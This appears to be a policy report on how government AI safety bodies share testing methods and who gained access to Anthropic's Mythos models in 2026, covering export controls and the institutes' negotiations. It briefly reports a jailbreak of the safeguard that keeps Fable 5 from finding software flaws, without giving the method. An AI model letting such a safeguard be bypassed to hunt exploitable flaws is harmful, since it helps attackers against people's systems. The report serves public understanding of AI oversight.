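| Setting standards | Takes part in international work and is developing a certification scheme | Helps to request European standards | Shares methods through the Network | Helps industry write voluntary standards |
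| Supervising companies | No | Yes | No | No |

The four bodies overlap most in developing methods. All of them work on ways to test agents and have had to deal with problems such as unreliable automatic graders. Some of this repetition is useful. Singapore and South Korea discovered how much a test system affects the score only because each had built one. But repetition also takes up the time of scarce specialists, and J-AISI in particular has few to spare.

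CAISI and J-AISI have also both tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model. J-AISI published its test, which measured how well several models can develop code for cyberattacks, after CAISI's assessment. According to the press account, GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, and J-AISI called the ability of open-weight models "limited". J-AISI's July overview had not listed any test of a named advanced model, so this is a change in what the institute does.

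Two independent tests of one model can be a good check if they measure the same thing. A score out of 16 from the Japanese institute is of little use to CAISI unless CAISI can run the same tasks. The Network's guidance on comparing results could help more than another joint exercise.

The bodies mostly write guidance for readers with different problems, so their guides rarely compete, though nobody seems to have planned this. A hospital that wants to check its chatbot can use J-AISI's guides. A developer that has to write a Model Report needs the AI Office's, and a company that tests models for others can use the texts from NIST and the Network.

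Legal powers explain most of the other differences. Only the AI Office supervises companies, and the European standards it helps to request will carry legal weight under the Act, while CAISI's standards are voluntary. UK AISI and CAISI have done far more pre-release testing because developers gave them access. The Network's members share methods, but they don't have equal access to models, because a developer that gives a new model to one member has no duty to give it to the others.

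### Whether one body uses another's results

The bodies regularly use each other's tools. In the cybersecurity test, the AI Office and others ran CAISI's version of Cybench on Inspect, the British software. South Korea also built its 2026 test system on Inspect. Lessons from the multilingual test, which included Japanese data, changed how the members tested agents. For example, they used two grading models instead of one and kept the automatic grades separate from the sheet that the human graders filled in.

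It is much harder to find a case in which one body relied on another's assessment of a particular model. The published joint tests could hardly support such reliance, since they did not name the models. UK AISI shares some findings privately with allied governments, so there may be unpublished cases.

As a regulator, the Commission has particular reasons to be cautious about using other institutes' results. If it used a British or Japanese result against a company, it would have to defend the test in court, including its prompts, settings and grading. It might be unable to do so if the other institute had promised the developer confidentiality. Developers might also share less with UK AISI or J-AISI if they expected the results to reach a body that can have them fined. The Commission could avoid both problems by repeating the test with its own staff, using the same method, but this would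 save less work than relying on the existing result.

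## Who got to test Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

A government that cannot rely on another institute's results needs access to a model to test it itself. In 2026, governments wanted to examine Claude Mythos more than any other model. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the general public, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with some safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks.

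### The British test in April

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 organisations that it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, were to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

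UK AISI received the model for a different purpose, to judge how dangerous it was. No other government body outside the United States is known to have done this in April, and the think tank CEPA calls the institute the only non-American tester. On 13 April UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version completed a second simulation a month later, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved that simulation before.

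Within days of the results, the British government cited the institute's tests in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (15 April 2026) to warn company leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to need rare expertise.

EU governments had no test results of their own to share. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's agency said it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, though it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not say whether they had discussed Mythos. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for getting access to such models.

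In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The terms matter because they limit what a tester can find out. One evaluator may only be able to query a model through an API, while another can examine its internal workings or training environment. The London think tank RUSI described these differences in a report covered by Bug's Croatian article *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*.

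### Japan's access for cyber defence

Japan sought Mythos mainly to protect its banks, and its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, played a leading role. On 12 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told her that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026) reports that three days later an Anthropic executive, Michael Sellitto, met the chairman of the ruling party's cybersecurity group and promised that the company would cooperate with Japan on defending against cyberattacks.

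Access came about a week later than Bessent had said. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and Katayama said they included the Japanese government and several financial institutions (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026). Bessent, a US cabinet member, had announced Anthropic's decision three weeks before the company did, which suggests that the US government already had some say in who received Mythos, although no public order then required its approval.

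Ministers said the purpose was defence. Katayama said access would strengthen security and that Japanese banks must not fall behind those of other countries, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies to fix vulnerable programs. The government did not say whether any company outside finance had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The detailed terms are not public.

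There is no public evidence that J-AISI or any other Japanese body evaluated the safety of a Mythos model. The reports of Japan's access do not mention J-AISI. J-AISI's published test of how well models write code for cyberattacks scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but the press account of the test gives no score for Mythos.

A bank using Mythos for defence looks for weaknesses in its own software, while an evaluator tests what an attacker could do with the model. J-AISI could have run such a test in private under its memorandum with Anthropic, but it was short of evaluators, and the government did not ask it to evaluate models' cyber capabilities until the revised AI Basic Plan in July.

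### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ten days after Japan got its access and while ENISA was still negotiating. Foreign nationals could no longer use either model, even if they worked for American AI companies. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws for its users. Officials also worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services could misuse such models, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

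The order applied to allies as well as rivals. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable before their release. Another speaker complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times story.

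On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it without an export licence, but organisations not on the approved list still needed one. The government later eased the restrictions further, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get access to Mythos.

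OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. It limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and gave the authorities the partners' details. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump's early June executive order had promised a voluntary procedure for sharing models with the government, but OpenAI executives said it did not exist yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* (2026) reported.

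By August the government's role had apparently become routine. CNBC's sources said Anthropic needed government approval to add partners to Glasswing, and OpenAI needed it for Daybreak, a comparable programme. The White House called participation voluntary, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

In April the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objected that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos. Two months later, critics objected that the government had too much control. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, said nobody knew how officials picked the approved companies. Altman supported extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

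### ENISA gets Mythos 5 and Britain misses Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to vetted American organisations. UK AISI had not tested it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times story reporting that comparable American organisations did get access.

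Anthropic did not explain the decision, saying only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked the company to exclude the institute, but they had no confirmation. The Cabinet Office had already worried about losing access. In August the Financial Times reported that the office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

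On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Anthropic had just replaced that model with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not get. The British had tested Mythos 5 before its June release.

OpenAI gave the EU access to its models faster than Anthropic did. Regnier said in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had just come out. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, but Regnier did not say whether ENISA had received it that early. OpenAI was also slightly faster in Japan, where major banks got its GPT-5.5-Cyber model about a week before they got Mythos.

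| Body | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested in April and May | Tested before release | No access in September |
| ENISA | No known test | Testing by 10 September | No access in September |
| Japan's government | Access in June, for cyber defence | No known access | No known access |
| J-AISI and the AI Office | No known test | No known test | No known test |

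### The White House request and the British answer

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

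Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior US official said the same policy applied to "every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This has some logic, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. But Britain uses much of the same software, and a delay gives its government less time to prepare.

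UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He stressed that it still had "trusted relationships" with developers and had tested Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. An AFP article in Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, described this as a reversal of the American position.

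The White House had asked companies to hold models back only until American agencies had reviewed them, so "reversal" may be too strong a word. UK AISI could receive a model after that review and still have it before the public does. Also, the one model Narayan named came from Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether the institute now had Mythos 5.1.

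The length of the interruption is also unclear. Ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so a figure such as 17 days, roughly the time between the first reports and Narayan's speech, is only an estimate. The government had told Parliament in January that it gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, it does name some models when the news is good, as it did with Astra and Argon.

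### Why ENISA and not the AI Office

Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has publicly explained why the model went to ENISA. The most likely reason is that Anthropic was sharing Mythos with Glasswing's members for defensive use, and ENISA helps European governments and companies defend themselves against cyberattacks.

ENISA also cannot fine Anthropic, whereas the Commission can. A developer might well be more willing to show a model's weaknesses to a cybersecurity agency than to a regulator. This protection is limited, because ENISA also supports DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office. Whether ENISA may share its results with the Office would depend on the terms agreed with Anthropic, which are not public.

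The AI Office can also learn about Anthropic's models from the Model Reports that the company must send it under the Code of Practice. These reports give the Office information that ENISA has no right to demand, but they don't replace access to the model itself.

Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" and cited no legal power. ENISA was testing Mythos by agreement, much as UK AISI does, rather than under Article 92 of the AI Act.

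### Why the AI Act did not settle the matter sooner

Much of the delay arose because the Commission could not order an evaluation until more than two months after Anthropic made its offer in late May. By the time officials had consulted the AI Board and found outside experts, ENISA might already have had the model.

The American order created a harder problem, because a European demand would not exempt Anthropic from a US law against giving a model to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking that law and refusing the Commission. The Commission could threaten a fine for refusing, but a court might hesitate to uphold one against a company whose own government had forbidden it to comply.

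It was also unclear whether the Act covered the Mythos models, since its duties apply to models on the EU market. The Commission could reasonably argue that Mythos 5 was on that market if Europeans could buy Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model and which Anthropic meant for general use. That argument would have been harder to make for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

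The Act also does not give the AI Office a right to test each new model before release, as UK AISI does by agreement. If the Commission's powers had applied from April, it could have investigated a risk in a model already on the market, but the powers would not have given Europe the same early access.

### Law, skill or American permission

Legal power does not explain well who got Mythos first. UK AISI tested two versions before release without a legal right to any, while the EU, which had the most powerful law, waited until September. European law also cannot explain why ENISA had OpenAI's newest model but not Anthropic's, because both companies have signed the Code and have the same duties under the Act.

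The law may still have helped the EU in its negotiations. The Commission had warned that it might use its new powers to get Mythos, and ENISA's access became public less than six weeks after those powers began. Anthropic had good reason to settle before the Commission used them. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, and Washington had eased its restrictions since then, so the timing does not show how much the threat contributed.

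Technical skill and trust explain the British lead in April much better. UK AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models and had its own cyberattack simulations ready, so it could publish a result within a week. Japan's Cabinet Office credited it with about 90 specialists and "privileged access" to leading models. A developer gets useful criticism from such a tester and takes less risk in giving it a dangerous model. RUSI warned that every outsider with access creates another opportunity for theft or espionage, often through ordinary failings such as stolen passwords or accounts left open. An institute with a good security record therefore has an advantage that a new one cannot acquire quickly.

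But the same institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1, even though its skills had not declined since April and OpenAI trusted it with Astra that same month. Japan's case also suggests that testing skill did not determine access. Its government and banks received Mythos after a promise from the US Treasury secretary, and there is no sign that Anthropic first looked at how well J-AISI could test models.

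US government permission best explains events from June onwards. The export order cut off every foreign user, regardless of skill, and was eased first for American organisations. The September request put US agencies ahead of Britain's. It is less certain that Washington kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, because Anthropic never gave its reasons, but the company said it was coordinating wider access with the US government.

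US government permission does not fully explain who got access either. Nothing public suggests that the government chose UK AISI as a tester in April. While Mythos 5.1 stayed in the United States, both UK AISI and ENISA had access to Astra, which OpenAI considered a serious cyber risk. The government may have treated the two models differently, or the companies may have asked for different things. US approval seems to have become a condition for foreign access to the most capable models, but the developer's trust in a tester still affects who gets access once the government allows it.

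This makes access hard to plan for. Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that Britain could not rely on having the most advanced models, and cited the June order as evidence, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Narayan nearly conceded this on the day he announced that access would continue. He told reporters that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.
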